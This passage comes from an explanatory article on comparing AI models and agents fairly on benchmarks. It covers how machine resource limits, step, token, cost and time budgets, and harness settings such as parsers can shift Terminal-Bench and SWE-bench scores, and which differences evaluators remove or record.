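Freezing the documents makes the test less like ordinary use, where pages change and agents have to cope with missing or unreliable ones. To test for that, an evaluator can run all the models on the live web at the same time, repeat the runs and save every page the agents see. Live runs work well for comparing products, but frozen documents are better for comparing models. An evaluator comparing models can add some live runs to check whether the same model still leads.

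### Memory, processors and crashes

The computer that runs an agent's commands can also affect its score. In an experiment published in February 2026 as *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allocations of machine resources. Scores differed by 6 points between the largest and smallest allocations (p < 0.01), which is often more than the gap between the leaders on a public ranking.

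The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task, but evaluators enforce these figures differently. If the recommended memory is also the hard limit, the system shuts down the container when a program briefly needs more, perhaps while installing a package, and the attempt fails for a reason unrelated to the model's ability. According to Rentier Digital's *The AI Model You Chose Was Picked by a Server*, Anthropic's setup stopped containers as soon as they reached the limit, while the host behind the public leaderboard let them exceed it temporarily.

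ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises the effect of giving agents extra resources. Increases up to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, while larger increases helped agents solve tasks they had previously failed. For example, an agent with plenty of memory can load a large software package to solve a problem, while one with little memory has to write something leaner. Running a benchmark with different resource limits therefore tests somewhat different skills.

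Anthropic proposed that evaluators set a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a separate hard limit for each task, close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability* reports the advice that readers should be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the evaluators document their machines.

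A lead of more than three points can still be unreliable, because the three-point minimum allows for differences in machines but not for the variation between reruns that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. If both models run on the same machines, much of the 6-point effect should cancel, except for any difference caused by one model tending to use more memory than the other.

The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 of the benchmark. They first ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose settings that didn't affect the final scores. They also adopted a numbering system in which any change to the agent's resources requires a new major version, and every agent must be retested.

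Infrastructure problems can also change which tasks count toward a score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks on o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how it did on the 23 missing tasks.

### Four ways to give equal budgets

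Evaluators also have to decide when to stop an agent. They can give every model the same limit on steps, tokens, dollars or minutes, and each choice favours different models.

In this invented example, M1 writes 1,000 tokens per step, costs $20 per million tokens and produces 50 tokens per second. M2 writes 4,000 tokens per step, costs $2.50 per million and produces 100 per second. M1 needs 40 steps to fix a bug and M2 needs 30. For simplicity, the example leaves out input costs and command run time.

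| Budget | M1 needs | M2 needs | Limit | Which model finishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 40 | 30 | 35 | M2 |
| Tokens | 40,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 | M1 |
| Money | $0.80 | $0.30 | $0.50 | M2 |
| Time | 13 min 20 s | 20 min | 15 min | M1 |

Both models can fix the bug, but each limit in the table stops one of them. M2 fails under the token limit because it writes too many tokens, but it passes under the cost limit because its price is low. It generates tokens twice as fast as M1 but writes so many more that it still finishes later.

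For a model that takes N steps, writes t tokens per step, costs p per token and produces v tokens per second:

tokens = N × t
money = N × t × p
time = N × t / v

Two models given the same number of steps get the same number of tokens only if t is the same for both. If they get the same number of tokens, they get the same amount of money only if p is the same, and the same amount of time only if v is the same. No setting can equalise all four budgets for models that differ in t, p and v. For instance, if M1 and M2 get the same number of tokens, M1 gets four times as many steps, eight times as much money and twice as much time as M2.

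The units can also vary between models and runs. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the same number of tokens can hold different amounts of text. Prices change, so a dollar limit set in March may buy more in June. How long a task takes depends on how busy the host is. A step needs a definition too, because some models can make several tool calls in one turn, which the harness could count as one step or several. OpenAI lets programmers restrict its models to one call per turn, which makes counting easier but may slow down a model that works well with several.

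A generous limit makes the choice of rule less important. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every agent eight hours per task, and leading models rarely or never run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did, and it also hit the output length limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, so the Sonnet run would be cheaper only if its tokens cost, on average, less than 30% as much as Opus's. A ranking by score alone doesn't show these differences, so evaluators who set generous limits should publish tokens, cost and time beside the scores.

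Evaluators can also rescore the logs of such a run under tighter limits, as Liu and Han did. Evaluators have to decide in advance whether to grade unfinished work, since some attempts that Arjmandi's time limit cut off had already produced a passing fix. They need to consider limits on a single response just as carefully, as OpenCode's cut-off for long reasoning showed.

### What to remove and what to record

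Whether a difference is unfair depends partly on whether it belongs to the model. The table shows a reasonable way to separate differences that belong to the model from those that don't, for an evaluator comparing models rather than products.

| Difference | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict mode on for some models only | Remove | The harness can check every model's calls in the same way |
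| A missing or wrong parser | Remove | The model may have written a good call |
| Hidden engine defaults | Remove | The evaluator can override them on self-hosted models |
| Reasoning dropped between calls | Remove | The harness can send it back |
| Memory, processors and saved web pages | Remove | The evaluator controls them |
| The provider's wording around the schemas | Record | The evaluator can't change it |
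| A closed model's engine, chips and traffic | Record | Only the host controls them |
| A provider's filter that blocks a request | Record separately | The model never received the task |
| The model's own refusals | Count as the model's | The model received the task and declined |
| The number of tokens the model writes | Count as the model's | Users pay for them and wait for them |

The doubtful cases are speed and call format. Speed depends on the model's size and how much it writes, but also on the host's chips. An evaluator comparing models should therefore set loose time limits, while one comparing services can fairly include speed. A model trained on only one call format is less flexible than one that can use several, but this weakness will rarely affect users if they all run the model with a suitable parser. Using each model's recommended parser and publishing the settings seems fairest,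 even though the parsers then differ.

For hosted models, Pape and colleagues ask evaluators to record the provider, the exact model name, the date, all settings, and any code the host supplies to identify its current system. They also recommend repeating important tests, because a host can change its software without announcing it.

### Do small differences matter?

Defenders of parity can reply that perfect equality is unnecessary, because the remaining differences are small and matter only when two scores are close. Pape and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They ranked their models in each engine on four benchmarks, and the order matched the reference program's in 19 of 20 cases. In the exception, two models swapped places on GPQA Diamond, and the one that moved ahead led by one question out of 198.

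Repairing a benchmark can also raise scores while leaving rankings mostly unchanged. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points, yet the rankings of 19 agents before and after had a correlation of 0.958. With 19 agents, that correlation corresponds to a typical shift of about one and a half places, which could easily change which agent comes first.

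Small differences can also add up. If schemas, serving and machines each shift the gap between two models by 1.5 points in unrelated directions, the typical combined shift is √3 × 1.5, or 2.6 points. If all three favour the same model, the combined shift is 4.5 points. Repeating the test doesn't remove these shifts, because averaging reduces random variation but not a constant difference. Pape and colleagues ran the DeepSeek model twelve times in Ollama and got the same low score every time.

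The reply holds for a 15-point lead between two models whose requests and calls went through properly. Large delivery faults can produce a gap of that size by themselves, as with the models that appeared to score 0% in Ollama, but they leave refused requests, empty replies and unread calls in the logs, which an evaluator can check for in an afternoon. For a 2-point lead, clean logs aren't enough, and the evaluator would need to rerun both models with the suspect conditions changed.
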